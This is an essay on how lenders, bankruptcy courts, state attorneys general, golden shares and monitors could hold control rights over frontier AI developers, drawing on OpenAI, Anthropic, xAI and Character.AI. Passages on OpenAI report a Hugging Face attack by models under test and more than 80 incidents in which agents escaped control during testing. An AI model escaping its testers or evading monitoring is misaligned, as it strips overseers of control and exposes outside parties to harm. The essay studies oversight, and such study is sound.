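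In *Creditor Control Rights and Firm Investment Policy*, Nini, Smith and Sufi (2009) examined 3,720 loan agreements between banks and public companies and found that 32% explicitly limited the borrower's capital spending. Banks were more likely to add a limit as the borrower's credit worsened. Companies with new limits invested less, and their market value and operating performance later improved.

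*Creditor Control Rights, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value* (2012) examined the filings of all American non-financial public companies from 1996 to 2008. Each year, 10% to 20% of them reported breaking a financial covenant. These companies then bought fewer businesses, reduced their debt, paid less to shareholders and replaced their chief executives more often. Most had not missed a payment, so lenders gained influence well before insolvency.

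A lender could use similar terms to slow an AI developer by limiting its orders for chips. But these studies measured spending and company value, not safety, and a lender that demands savings may accept cuts to the security team as readily as cuts to the next training run. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) found that injury rates at American companies rose with debt and when cash flow fell, so pressure to repay can make a company more dangerous even if it also raises the company's value.

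Lenders have also been asking for less control. Hwang and colleagues collected 7,638 corporate loan agreements from 2011 to 2021 and coded their covenants by hand, including exceptions that can leave a seemingly strict covenant with almost no effect. Financial covenants became less common over the period, as earlier research had suggested, and so did governance covenants, such as those that might let a lender deal directly with the borrower's board.

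The lawyers they interviewed blamed regulation, competition between lenders, the splitting of loans among many investors, and the growth of lending outside banks. Hwang and colleagues argue that covenants could still serve social ends. In AI, that would require lenders to insist on terms that most other lenders have been giving up, and a popular developer could borrow elsewhere.

### A loan against chips and a loan against everything

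Suppose Alder, the invented developer, wants $5 billion. It could raise the money through a special-purpose company, Alder Chips. Investors put in $1.5 billion, a lender adds $5 billion, and Alder Chips buys $6.5 billion of chips and leases them to Alder. The lender takes a security interest in the chips, the lease and the bank account that receives the rent, but has no claim on Alder's models.

Alternatively, Alder could borrow the $5 billion itself and give the lender a security interest in everything it owns, including its bank accounts, customer contracts, code and model weights.

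Two years later, each loan has fallen to $4 billion, and Alder stops paying. The chips have aged and would now sell for $2.6 billion. The chip lender can end the lease, take the chips, and sell or lease them to someone else. A sale would leave the lender $1.4 billion short. Alder Chips could claim the unpaid rent from Alder, but it would have to share whatever was available with Alder's other unsecured creditors.

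The company lender has more options. It can take over Alder's bank accounts and collect payments from Alder's customers, which would soon leave Alder unable to pay its staff. It can also sell the weights. American commercial law requires such a sale to be "commercially reasonable", but this standard mainly concerns the price and how the lender conducts the sale, rather than whether the buyer can keep a dangerous model secure.

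| | Loan to Alder Chips | Loan to Alder |
|---|---|---|
| Property securing the loan | The chips, the lease and the rent account | Everything Alder owns, including the weights |
| What the lender can stop directly | Work on those chips | Nearly all work, by taking the cash |
| What happens to the unreleased Model C | Alder keeps it and can run it on other chips | The lender can sell it |
| What the lender can recover | $2.6 billion from the chips, plus part of the unpaid rent | Up to the full $4 billion, depending on what the assets fetch |

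The company lender also has a reason to sell too quickly. Suppose a buyer offers $4 billion for the weights and code today. In a year, they are equally likely to fetch $8 billion or $2 billion, an average of $5 billion, so waiting is better for Alder's creditors and shareholders as a group. But the lender can never collect more than the $4 billion it is owed, so waiting would bring it $4 billion or $2 billion, an average of $3 billion. It would rather take today's offer, even from a buyer with poor security.

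The chip loan seems safer for the public, because a default does not put Model C up for sale. A default could still disrupt safety work if Alder ran its monitoring on those chips. The chips may also be in servers that hold copies of the weights, so the lease should require Alder to erase those copies before the lender collects the machines. And if the default triggered cross-default clauses in Alder's other loans, the whole company could fail, even though the chip lender's own right is narrow.

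### How xAI and Meta have borrowed

xAI has used both structures. Hindustan Times' *Musk Allies to Raise Up to $12 Billion for xAI Chips* reports that it pledged the intellectual property behind Grok as part of the collateral for $5 billion of debt in June 2025. That would presumably have included the weights. After SpaceX absorbed xAI in February 2026, it used the bridge loan to repay xAI's earlier loans and its secured notes, which had carried 12.5% interest. The new loan cost at most 1.75 percentage points above a benchmark rate and had no collateral. Lenders who could rely on a large satellite business apparently did not need a claim on Grok.

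xAI got many of its chips through special-purpose companies. Apollo (2026), an investment firm, announced that its funds had led a $3.5 billion financing for Valor Compute Infrastructure. That company was buying $5.4 billion of equipment, including Nvidia chips, and leasing it to an xAI subsidiary. Nvidia invested too, so the chips' maker was helping to pay for their purchase. Techzine later reported that Apollo was close to lending a similar vehicle another $3.4 billion, in Techzine's *Apollo and xAI close in on $3.4 billion deal for Nvidia chips*.

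These leases expose SpaceX to risk, not only the special-purpose companies. *Elon Musk's best friend could make more than $100 billion* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that three leases with Valor oblige the xAI subsidiary to pay close to $20 billion, and that SpaceX guarantees the payments. SpaceX's auditor, PwC, judged that the subsidiary had kept effective control of the chips. PwC treated the deals as loans, so SpaceX had to record about $9 billion of debt. Valor's founder, Antonio Gracias, sits on SpaceX's board. A lender's representative on the board might notice trouble early, but two governance experts told Fortune they doubted that unrelated parties would have agreed to the same terms.

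SpaceX has since arranged a much larger deal of the same type. In October it announced a binding commitment for a chip lease of about $40 billion with an entity managed by Apollo, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Wanted 30,000 Nvidia Racks but May Get 20,000*. UA.News' *Space company SpaceX raises $44 billion for Nvidia chips through SPV* (2026) says Saturn Funding Trust will sell $40.2 billion of securities to fund the chip purchase. Thousands of investors might own parts of that debt, and each would have little reason to ask how SpaceX uses the chips.

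In October 2025, Meta announced a special-purpose joint venture with the investment firm Blue Owl to build a whole data centre, its Hyperion site in Louisiana, for about $27 billion. Blue Owl's funds own 80% and Meta owns 20%. Meta leases the site for four years at a time and can extend. If it leaves within the first 16 years of operation, it may have to cover part of any fall in the site's value, up to a cap. The investors have a claim on the buildings and power equipment, but not on Meta's models or social networks.

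Lenders may be more willing to lend against a set of chips than to the company that runs them. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, borrows through separate companies such as CoreWeave Financing DDTL V, the borrower in CoreWeave's *Credit Agreement* (2026). UA.News reports that investors wanted to lend far more than the $4.3 billion CoreWeave was seeking against chips tied to a Meta contract. In the same week, CoreWeave's corporate bonds yielded more than 16%, a sign that investors saw a high risk of default.

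### Anthropic's credit terms

Anthropic's October filing to go public describes a five-year, $15 billion credit line from banks led by Morgan Stanley. The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026) reports that the deal included guarantees and security interests, which the banks will release if two of the three main rating agencies give Anthropic an investment-grade rating. If the collateral includes Claude's weights, those ratings would end the banks' claim on them.

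In both the SpaceX and Anthropic cases, lenders' rights shrink as the developer gets financially stronger. That makes sense for a bank, because a rich borrower is more likely to repay, but it works poorly for safety oversight, because the developers with the most money can usually train the most capable models.

Much of Anthropic's borrowing happens outside the company. A special-purpose company raised $35 billion in a deal called Big Sky to buy chips and rent them to Anthropic, and a second special-purpose company will use $63 billion of financing to buy chips and networking equipment from Broadcom. If Anthropic stops paying under the second deal, Broadcom has promised to cover any shortfall between the equipment's sale price and 72.5% of the amount outstanding, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. If $50 billion were outstanding and the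 equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $16.25 billion.

This guarantee gives the senior lenders less reason to watch Anthropic and gives Broadcom more. But Broadcom sells chips, so it gains when Anthropic trains and runs more models. It has also agreed to accept up to $42 billion of convertible notes from Anthropic in place of rent. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the rate rises to 13% for notes issued during a "Breach Period". According to UA.News, the higher rate applies if Anthropic misses revenue conditions. Interest is added to the debt every quarter, so $1 billion of notes would grow to about $1.31 billion in three years at 9%, and to about $1.47 billion at 13%.

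Rijo adds that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. Contracts like these make it more expensive for Anthropic to delay a release, whatever the reason. The company can probably afford a short delay, since UA.News reports that it had $146.6 billion in cash, investments and available credit at the end of September. But it has also promised to spend $895.4 billion on data centres through 2045, which it can only do if revenue keeps growing.

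### Should lenders hold safety powers?

A lender could make safety a condition of its loan. A covenant might require Alder to host outside evaluators, give the lender a summary of their findings, or fix serious faults by a deadline. The lender could enforce these terms without a new law, and in more than one country. If an independent evaluator decided whether Alder had complied, the lender would not need to understand the models itself.

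Lenders bear only a small part of the harm from a disaster. Suppose a lender would lose $3 billion if Alder collapsed, and releasing Model C would raise the chance of full repayment from 80% to 90%. That increase is worth $300 million to the lender. If the release also carried a 1% chance of a disaster that bankrupted Alder and cost strangers $100 billion, the lender's expected loss from the disaster would be only $30 million, so it would favour the release even though strangers' expected loss would be $1 billion. Insurers' limited cover creates a similar gap, but a lender to a struggling company has an extra reason to take risks, because the company needs new revenue to repay it.

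A safety covenant might also make developers more secretive. If reporting an escaped model put Alder in default on $5 billion of debt, its executives would have a strong reason to decide that the escape did not count. A lender that learned of the escape might also keep quiet, because a public default would reduce the value of its loan. It would probably waive the breach for a fee. A lender that competes with its borrower, as Amazon does with Anthropic, could use a safety covenant to delay a rival's release.

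Lenders are better placed to support a regulator than to replace one. Loan contracts could require a developer to keep any licence and undergo any audit required by law, and could let the lender pass safety information to the government without breaching confidentiality. A regulator could also ask lenders to notify it before seizing chips or weights. The regulator, whose job is to protect the public, would still decide whether a model is safe.

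### Liability for lenders that take charge

American law on polluted land shows how liability can change what lenders do. The federal Superfund law, passed in 1980, can make a site's owner or operator pay to clean it up. It exempted lenders that held property mainly to protect a security interest, provided they did not take part in management. Courts then had to decide how much involvement would make a lender lose the exemption.

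Fleet Factors lent money to a cloth-printing company in Georgia and took a security interest in its plant and equipment. After the company failed, Fleet hired a firm to auction some of the equipment. Federal officials later found 700 drums of toxic chemicals and 44 truckloads of material containing asbestos, and spent almost $400,000 dealing with them. The government alleged that Fleet had decided when the failing company would ship goods and lay off workers, and had controlled access to the plant.

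In *United States v. Fleet Factors* (1990), a federal appeals court held that a lender could be liable if its part in a company's financial management showed a "capacity to influence" the company's treatment of hazardous waste, even if the lender did not run the plant or make decisions about waste. Banks complained that ordinary loan terms might expose them to clean-up bills far larger than their loans. A lender could respond by watching borrowers more carefully, but it could also ask for fewer rights or refuse to lend.

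In 1996 Congress narrowed the rule so that an unused power to control a borrower no longer makes a lender liable. A lender may inspect the site, include environmental covenants in the loan, demand a clean-up and renegotiate after a default. It becomes liable if it takes over decisions about environmental compliance or runs most of the business day to day. After foreclosing, it can keep its protection if it tries to sell the property at the earliest practicable, commercially reasonable time.

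A similar rule for AI would let a lender insist on an embedded assessment without becoming responsible for everything the developer did. If the lender ordered Alder to switch off a monitor because it slowed the product down, the lender would share liability for the result, which would discourage the most dangerous kind of interference. The protection for quick resale would need to change, because a hurried sale could transfer model weights to a buyer who cannot protect them, whereas reselling a polluted factory does not move the pollution.

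The rule would also give lenders little reason to look for danger, since it would protect a lender that asked no questions as much as one that inspected every month. Congress accepted that weakness for land partly because environmental agencies could inspect sites themselves, but American AI regulators mostly cannot inspect developers.

### Who controls the weights after a bankruptcy filing

An American company usually files for bankruptcy under Chapter 11, which lets it keep operating while it reorganises. The filing immediately stops most creditors from collecting debts or seizing property. The company's managers normally stay in charge, supervised by a bankruptcy court. In a Chapter 7 case, a trustee takes over and sells what the company owns. The trustee might be an experienced accountant or lawyer who has never had to protect anything like a frontier model.

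Anthropic's board would therefore keep control of the weights at first. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects most of the directors, and a single share held through a founders' company will carry 50.1% of the vote on most other matters. Neither arrangement would be secure in bankruptcy, because a court can approve a plan that cancels the old shares and gives new ones to creditors. If Anthropic sold its models instead, the trust would still elect directors, but the company would no longer own Claude.

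Lenders would regain influence because the company would need cash. Anthropic's computing cost about $49 million a day in the first half of 2026. A bankrupt developer with costs like these would need a new loan very quickly, and courts often let such loans rank ahead of older debts. The new lender could require the company to cut its budget or sell its main assets within two months. If the lender wanted to save money by closing the alignment team, the managers might have to agree or shut the company down.

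A bankrupt developer's right to keep leased chips depends on whether the court treats the lease as a true lease or a loan. If a special-purpose company truly owns the chips, the developer can keep using them only if it makes up the missed rent and continues with the lease. Otherwise the owner gets them back. If the court decides that the lease was really a loan, the chips belong to the developer and the bankruptcy filing stops the lender from taking them. PwC treated xAI's leases as loans, but the court applies its own legal test and does not have to follow the auditor.

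### Sale to the highest bidder

A bankrupt company can sell its assets under Section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code. Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026) explains that, under certain conditions, the buyer gets them "free and clear" of other parties' claims. The company usually holds an auction, and the judge approves the highest or otherwise best offer. The judge therefore has some room to consider factors other than price, such as whether the buyer can complete the deal. But the managers and the court are mainly trying to raise money for creditors, and nobody in the case has a duty to determine which bidder would handle the model weights most safely.

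A lender with a security interest in the weights has an advantage at the auction, because it can normally bid the debt it is owed instead of cash. Alder's company lender could bid its $4 billion claim and acquire Model C without spending more money. A bank that did this would probably try to resell the model soon, because it would employ nobody who knew how to run it.

Weights also differ from most property because a seller can copy them. One buyer might pay $4 billion for the only copy of Model C, while five buyers might pay $1 billion each for a copy. Selling five copies would raise more money, but it would also create five places from which a thief could steal the model. Even an ordinary auction adds some risk, since bidders will want to test the model and study its design before making an offer.

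Morgan Lewis notes that doubts about what an AI company owns can complicate a sale, and that courts disagree about when a bankrupt company can keep certain contracts. Under one New York bankruptcy court's test, a company still run by its managers could keep such a contract but not transfer it to a buyer. If Alder had trained Model C with data or software licensed under such a contract, the buyer might need a new agreement with the licensor.

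The buyer may also fall outside the state AI laws, because a company that only ran Model C would not have trained a model above the compute threshold. A newly formed buyer would also not count as a large developer, because it would have no revenue from the previous year. Legislators could close this gap by applying the duties to anyone who acquires the weights of a covered model. Competition authorities and the federal committee that reviews foreign investment might examine the sale, but both have other purposes.

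### Which safety rules survive

Safety laws still apply to a bankrupt company. The rule that stops creditors from pursuing the company has an exception for governments using their "police and regulatory power", which covers public health and safety. A government can continue a case, obtain an order and enforce it, although it must wait alongside other creditors to collect most money judgments. If OpenAI went bankrupt, California could still ask a court to order changes to the company's practices over the Hugging Face breach, but it could not simply seize the profits it is seeking. A separate federal statute requires anyone running a bankrupt business to obey state law.

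The exception preserves only powers a government already has. Under the state AI laws, officials could still insist on reports while the weights were being auctioned, but would gain no new power to test the model or stop its use. A stop order under the proposed FRONTIER Act would probably continue to bind a bankrupt developer.

A trustee can normally abandon property that costs more to keep than it is worth. The Supreme Court limited this power in *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection* (1986). Quanta Resources, a bankrupt company that processed waste oil, had left more than 70,000 gallons of contaminated oil in leaking containers at a site in New York. When the trustee could not sell the site, he abandoned it, removed the guards and shut down the fire-suppression system. New York spent about $2.5 million cleaning it up.

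The Court ruled five to four that a trustee may not abandon property in violation of a law reasonably designed to protect public health or safety from identified hazards. It called this a narrow exception that does not cover speculative future dangers. Later courts have often asked whether the harm is imminent.

Abandoned weights would be less likely to leak by themselves than the waste oil in *Midlantic*, but a trustee might stop paying for the staff and systems that protect them. *Midlantic* would help only if a safety law required that protection and a court found the danger clear enough. California requires large developers to follow their published plans for securing weights, so a state could argue that dismissing the whole security team broke the law. A judge might still find the danger too unclear if nobody had yet tried to steal the weights.

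Deleting weights is the safest way to dispose of them, and it costs much less than cleaning up oil. But deletion would destroy what may be the company's most valuable property, so creditors would object. A statute could settle the question in advance by requiring developers to set aside enough money to guard the weights for several months and to notify a regulator before any transfer. Banking law goes further and lets a public authority take over a failing bank, but no American authority can take over a failing AI developer.

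### The Character.AI sale

Public officials have already intervened in a small AI bankruptcy. Character.AI ran chatbots that played friends or fictional characters, and faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. Kentucky sued its owner in 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) calls this the first state action against an AI chatbot. Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that the company, once worth more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October.

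Users' private conversations were among the assets a buyer might want. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) reports that the attorneys general objected to selling them. In early December a bidder won the auction with an offer of more than $32 million, which still needs court approval. The company's statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), says the service will keep running and user data will move with it, except for the accounts and data of people under 18.

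The officials seem to have got part of what they wanted, though the company might have excluded children's data anyway to avoid more lawsuits. Adults' conversations will still go to the buyer. States had a similar experience with the genetic-testing company 23andMe. They objected to the sale on 9 June 2025 (North Carolina Department of Justice, *Objection to Sale*, 2025). Eighteen days later, in *Chrome Holding Co* (2025), the bankruptcy court considered their objections under state genetic-privacy laws and approved a $305 million sale to a nonprofit led by the company's co-founder.

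In both cases officials could rely on laws about personal data. Spencer Fane's *The New Distressed Asset* warns that a bankruptcy sale may not override Californian or European privacy rules, so a buyer could still face enforcement. If a sale would violate the company's privacy policy, the court must also appoint a privacy ombudsman to advise it. There is no equivalent official to advise on whether a bidder can safely hold a powerful model. Congress could create one, with access to the weights and the bidders' security plans, and let the judge reject a higher offer based on that official's report.

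## Can rights over a whole company be limited to one purpose?

In the Character.AI and 23andMe cases, state officials acted only after a company had failed. In October 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California gained lasting rights over a healthy developer, OpenAI, because a charity controls it. OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must also consider a stated public purpose. Its parent is a nonprofit incorporated in Delaware and based in California, so the change could go ahead only if neither state objected.

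### The OpenAI terms

OpenAI's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, legally represents the people a charity is meant to benefit. In OpenAI's case, that means "all of humanity". She and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, negotiated with OpenAI for about a year before they accepted a revised plan. California's terms are in a signed contract, the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), and Delaware's terms are similar.

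OpenAI's nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them. Its Safety and Security Committee reviews how the company develops and deploys models. The committee can require safeguards and halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. OpenAI also agreed to a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, cannot be a director of the company, but he may attend all its board meetings and must receive the information its directors get.

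The states' own rights are milder. Senior managers must be available to meet California's officials every quarter, and the nonprofit's board members must be available twice a year. The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new company mission, a weakening of its special shares or a move of either headquarters out of the state. Bonta's office can demand information about the proposed change and hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. It has no veto, so it would have to go to court to block a change.

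Under the most unusual term, OpenAI's directors may consider only the company's mission on safety and security issues, not shareholders' financial interests. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. If two more weeks of testing would cost $500 million in sales, most boards could consider that loss, but OpenAI's could not if the delay were a safety issue. If managers present it as a scheduling question, the rule may never apply. The agreement doesn't define "safety and security", and Not For Private Gain (2026), a review by advocates who criticised the restructuring, points out that OpenAI has published neither its own definition nor the committee's contract.

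Directors can also use the mission to bring financial considerations back into their decisions. A director might argue that OpenAI needs revenue to stay ahead of less careful competitors, or that a faster release would help patients. A nonprofit scholar noticed in Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties* that the company had removed "safely" from the mission statement in a tax filing. The change may have little legal effect, because the California agreement takes the mission from the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation.

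### What has happened since

Kolter testified in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed. It had delayed others by asking for more data, and he recalled no resistance. His testimony is some evidence against the consumer advocate Robert Weissman's claim, made to The Philadelphia Inquirer in 2025, that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. But the public does not know why or when the delays happened, and the committee is older than the agreement, so they may have come before it.

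The Hugging Face attack is a harder case. OpenAI has not said whether the committee knew in May that agents were escaping. The agreement mentions halting releases, but the attack came from models that were being tested. The unpublished contract determines whether the committee could have stopped OpenAI from resuming those tests in July.

The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that they had any staff for this work. OpenAI's written procedure for deciding whether a model is safe to release still did not mention the committee's power to halt a release. Apart from Kolter, every member of the nonprofit's board also sat on the company's board, so most of the nonprofit's directors were overseeing their own decisions. OpenAI had promised that by late October 2026 a second director would serve only on the nonprofit's board, but by September it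 had not named one.

Delaware Attorney General Jennings had promised to sue OpenAI if necessary, according to Delaware Public Media's *Delaware and California AGs to act as OpenAI's watchdogs as company restructures* (2025). After the Hugging Face hack, Delaware and California both used their general investigative powers. California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena for more information about cybersecurity incidents. Baker's *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported that Delaware had also served a subpoena by early November.

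California's November lawsuit names both the nonprofit and the company. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public material and a few dozen redacted messages. It also says that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents during tests more than 80 times. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The company told CBS News that the state was singling it out over a problem every major laboratory has found (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

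Bonta's office brought the complaint under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which apply to any business, so it could have sued under them without the agreement. It had evidently not learned what it wanted to know from a year of scheduled meetings. The penalty is $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once against both defendants, the total would be only $400,000, and an order to change OpenAI's testing would matter far more. If the court counted each misled customer as a violation, the penalty could be enormous.

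Either side can take a dispute about the agreement to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and the agreement ends only if both consent in writing. The nonprofit's control is less durable, because it depends on a special class of shares that the nonprofit's own board can decide to give up. OpenAI reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, and investors might press the board to give up the special shares. California would probably get 21 days' notice, but the control that the agreement was meant to protect could end while the agreement stayed in force.

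### A security agreement and a golden share

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies, reviews foreign purchases of American companies for risks to national security. It can allow a purchase on conditions set out in a national security agreement. If a foreign fund wanted a stake in Alder, the invented developer, the committee could require Alder to keep the fund's staff away from Model C's weights. The condition would no longer be needed once the fund sold its shares, because the risk would be gone.

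The agreement behind Nippon Steel's $14.9 billion purchase of U.S. Steel in June 2025 covers much more than keeping secrets from a foreign owner. Friedman, McAllister and colleagues (2025), lawyers at Holland & Knight, report that Nippon Steel had to promise $11 billion of investment by 2028. The final deal also included a ten-year commitment to maintain production at existing plants, protection for union contracts and a $5,000 bonus for steelworkers, according to RealClearPennsylvania's *The Arsenal of Democracy Is Only as Strong as Its Steel* (2026), an opinion piece that supports the deal. The bonus has a much weaker link to defence than the obvious one that steel production has.

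The companies did not release the security agreement, so outsiders cannot check whether a government demand stays within it. The committee can fine a company that breaks such an agreement or ask a court to enforce it. In 2024, for example, it announced a $60 million penalty against T-Mobile for failing to prevent and promptly report unauthorised access to sensitive data. But a town that lost its steel mill could not sue under the agreement.

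The government also received a golden share, a single share with vetoes over listed decisions but no right to profits. U.S. Steel needs consent to change its name, move its headquarters from Pittsburgh or move its legal home, according to The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government ‘Golden Share’*. It also needs consent to move jobs abroad or reduce its footprint, according to S&P Global, and to idle plants, according to Semafor's *US Steel CEO says Nippon deal is paying off* (2026). The share lets the government appoint one director, and President Trump chose David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, in a letter printed in the Federal Register (2025).

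Trump said the share's purpose was to oversee U.S. Steel and keep its American plants running. He holds the vetoes personally while he is president. They then pass to the Treasury and Commerce departments, according to Metals Mine's *Trump now wields sweeping veto power over U.S. Steel*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the share perpetual when the deal was announced, so it should outlast the investment promises. David Plotinsky, who once ran the Justice Department's reviews of foreign investment, told S&P Global that it is "not normal" for the government to take shares in companies it reviews.

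Because the vetoes are in the company's charter, a court could probably undo a decision taken without the required consent. Nobody appears to have needed a court to do so. Trump claimed in 2025 to have stopped U.S. Steel from closing its plant in Granite City, Illinois. The company's chief executive, David Burritt, denied there had been a veto and said a furnace at the plant had restarted because demand rose, according to CBS News' *CEO David Burritt says U.S. Steel "absolutely" still an American company*.

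When Lutnick was asked in June 2026 whether the government had used the share, he replied "A little bit", according to CBS News' *Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary, talks U.S. Steel and "golden share"*. He said that if U.S. Steel considered cuts, officials would talk to the company about ways to grow instead, and that Burritt could settle a problem by phoning Lutnick or the president. The list of vetoes limits only what the president can formally forbid, so he can still ask for other things by phone, and a call leaves no decision for a judge to review.

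### Monitors at Volkswagen and Apple

A corporate monitor is an outsider, often a lawyer, who checks whether a company is correcting a particular fault. In 2017, a federal court in Detroit approved an agreement in which Volkswagen pleaded guilty over its emissions cheating and accepted a monitor for three years. The monitor could examine the company's compliance systems and recommend changes. If Volkswagen thought a recommendation was impractical or too expensive, it could propose an alternative, and if the two still disagreed, it could go to the Justice Department.

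Apple fought the monitor imposed on it, which forced the courts to define the limits of his powers. In *United States v. Apple* (2013), Judge Denise Cote found that the company had conspired with publishers to raise e-book prices. She appointed Michael Bromwich, a former Justice Department inspector general, to assess Apple's antitrust policies and training for two years, a term she could extend. He could interview staff and inspect documents.

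Bromwich asked early on to meet directors and senior executives, and he charged $1,100 an hour. Apple complained that he was conducting a roving investigation. In February 2014 a federal appeals court in New York refused to suspend his work but held the government to a narrow reading of his powers. He could seek only documents and interviews relevant to Apple's compliance programme and could not investigate whether employees were breaking the law. His term ended in October 2015 without an extension.

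The purpose limit held at Apple because both sides could take a dispute to a judge who wanted nothing from the company. Apple also had little reason to fear Bromwich, who could make recommendations but not close a business or cancel a product. California's case against OpenAI could end in a similar arrangement, with a monitor who spends two years checking whether the company supervises its agents during tests. The monitor might need to visit every research team, but would have no reason to look at advertising contracts.

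However, a monitor confined to written policies, as Bromwich was, might find that OpenAI had an excellent rule on watching agents and never learn that staff ignored it. An order for an AI developer should therefore let the monitor test whether safeguards work, as contracts with Anthropic and OpenAI have let evaluators do.

### Anthropic's trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of Anthropic's directors but has no list of decisions it can veto. The directors decide on budgets, mergers and who is chief executive as well as on safety, so the trust can influence almost anything Anthropic does. The trustees have no financial stake in the company under the design Anthropic described in 2023.

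That influence is broad but slow. OpenAI's committee can halt a release scheduled for next week, while Anthropic's trustees would have to persuade or replace the directors. Anthropic's directors can also consider lost revenue in a safety decision, which OpenAI's terms forbid. Both companies are public benefit corporations, but Anthropic follows Delaware's ordinary rule for such companies, which requires directors to balance shareholders' returns against the public purpose.

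Under the 2023 design, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. This protects the company from trustees who behave erratically, but trustees who repeatedly cost investors money could also lose their powers.

| Arrangement | Main powers | Stated purpose | When it ends | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's California terms | The nonprofit's committee can halt a release; the state gets notice and information | OpenAI's mission | When both parties agree in writing | The attorney general or the nonprofit |
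| U.S. Steel's security agreement | Government can enforce promises on investment and production | National security | Investment due by the end of 2028; production commitment lasts ten years | Federal government |
| U.S. Steel's golden share | Vetoes over listed decisions and one board seat | Keeping American plants running | No end date | The president, later two departments |
| Apple's monitor | Examining and recommending | Antitrust compliance | After two years, unless extended | The court, at either side's request |
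| Anthropic's trust | Electing most directors | Anthropic's public mission | No end date in the 2023 design | The company and some large, long-term shareholders |

### When the holder also wants something else

Even the OpenAI agreement has more than one purpose. It concerns a charity's mission, but its first term keeps both headquarters in California, and its preamble mentions jobs and tax revenue. A future attorney general might accept a weaker safety committee in exchange for a promise not to leave the state. The agreement doesn't forbid that trade, and the public might never hear of it because the meetings are private.

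U.S. Steel has strong reasons not to quarrel with the president. Burritt called Trump's tariffs a "game changer" for the company, and Trump could put pressure on it by threatening to lower them, without relying on a veto. An AI developer that sells to the Pentagon or needs export licences would have similar reasons to avoid a quarrel. Lutnick, who speaks for the government on the U.S. Steel golden share, also signed the June order against Anthropic's models. If his department held a golden share in Anthropic that covered only catastrophic risk, the company might still give way on an unrelated matter to keep his goodwill.

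Commercial aims can instead push directors towards leniency. OpenAI's nonprofit owns about a quarter of the company, a stake worth close to $200 billion. If halting a release cut the company's value by 5%, the nonprofit would lose about $10 billion that it could otherwise spend on curing diseases. The mission-only rule stops directors from protecting shareholders' profits, but a director could describe that $10 billion as money for humanity and use it to justify allowing the release.

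OpenAI has also proposed that AI companies give the federal government a 5% stake, according to Not For Private Gain. At the same valuation, OpenAI's stake would be worth about $40 billion, and the same 5% fall would cost the government $2 billion. That is a small sum for a government, but officials who had announced the stake as a success might hesitate to order a halt that visibly reduced its value. A lender with a veto has a stronger conflict of the same kind, since it can waive a breach for a fee. Anthropic's trustees have the smallest conflict of interest of any holder here because they own no shares.

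### Who can go to court

A company can usually sue if the holder exceeds its rights. Apple did so and won a narrower reading of those rights, while U.S. Steel has never tried. Whether a company sues depends largely on whether the holder has other ways to hurt it. Foreign investment law also makes suing harder, because courts can require a fair procedure but cannot review the president's decision to block a purchase.

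It is harder to find anyone who can sue when the holder ignores its duty. If OpenAI broke its promises and both attorneys general did nothing, a user or a company like Hugging Face could sue over harm it had suffered. It probably could not sue to enforce the agreement, which names only the state and the nonprofit as parties. Delaware law lets shareholders with at least 2% of a public benefit corporation, or less if it is listed, sue to make its directors balance their duties, but those shareholders would often gain from a faster release. Anthropic's 2023 design has a similar weakness, because the company and some large shareholders can enforce the trust but the public cannot.

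Having two holders helps a little, because Delaware could pursue OpenAI if California held back to protect a local employer, although the two offices have worked closely together so far. A law could also let an independent official, or another state, ask a judge to make the holder act on a serious warning. It could require any veto to be in writing, with a public reason tied to a listed danger, and void any consent that a company obtained by making a concession on another subject. Officials could still make such demands privately, but Alder's directors would have a legal ground for refusing to move a factory or drop a lawsuit in return for permission to release Model B.

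## How have other industries limited their inspectors?

The overseers of OpenAI, U.S. Steel and Apple each hold powers written for that company alone. Inspectors in banking, medicine and nuclear energy work under general rules, which limit them in different ways. American bank examiners can look at anything in a bank. Drug inspectors can enter a factory but may not read certain files. For decades, international nuclear inspectors mostly checked only the material that governments had declared.

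### What bank examiners can see and order

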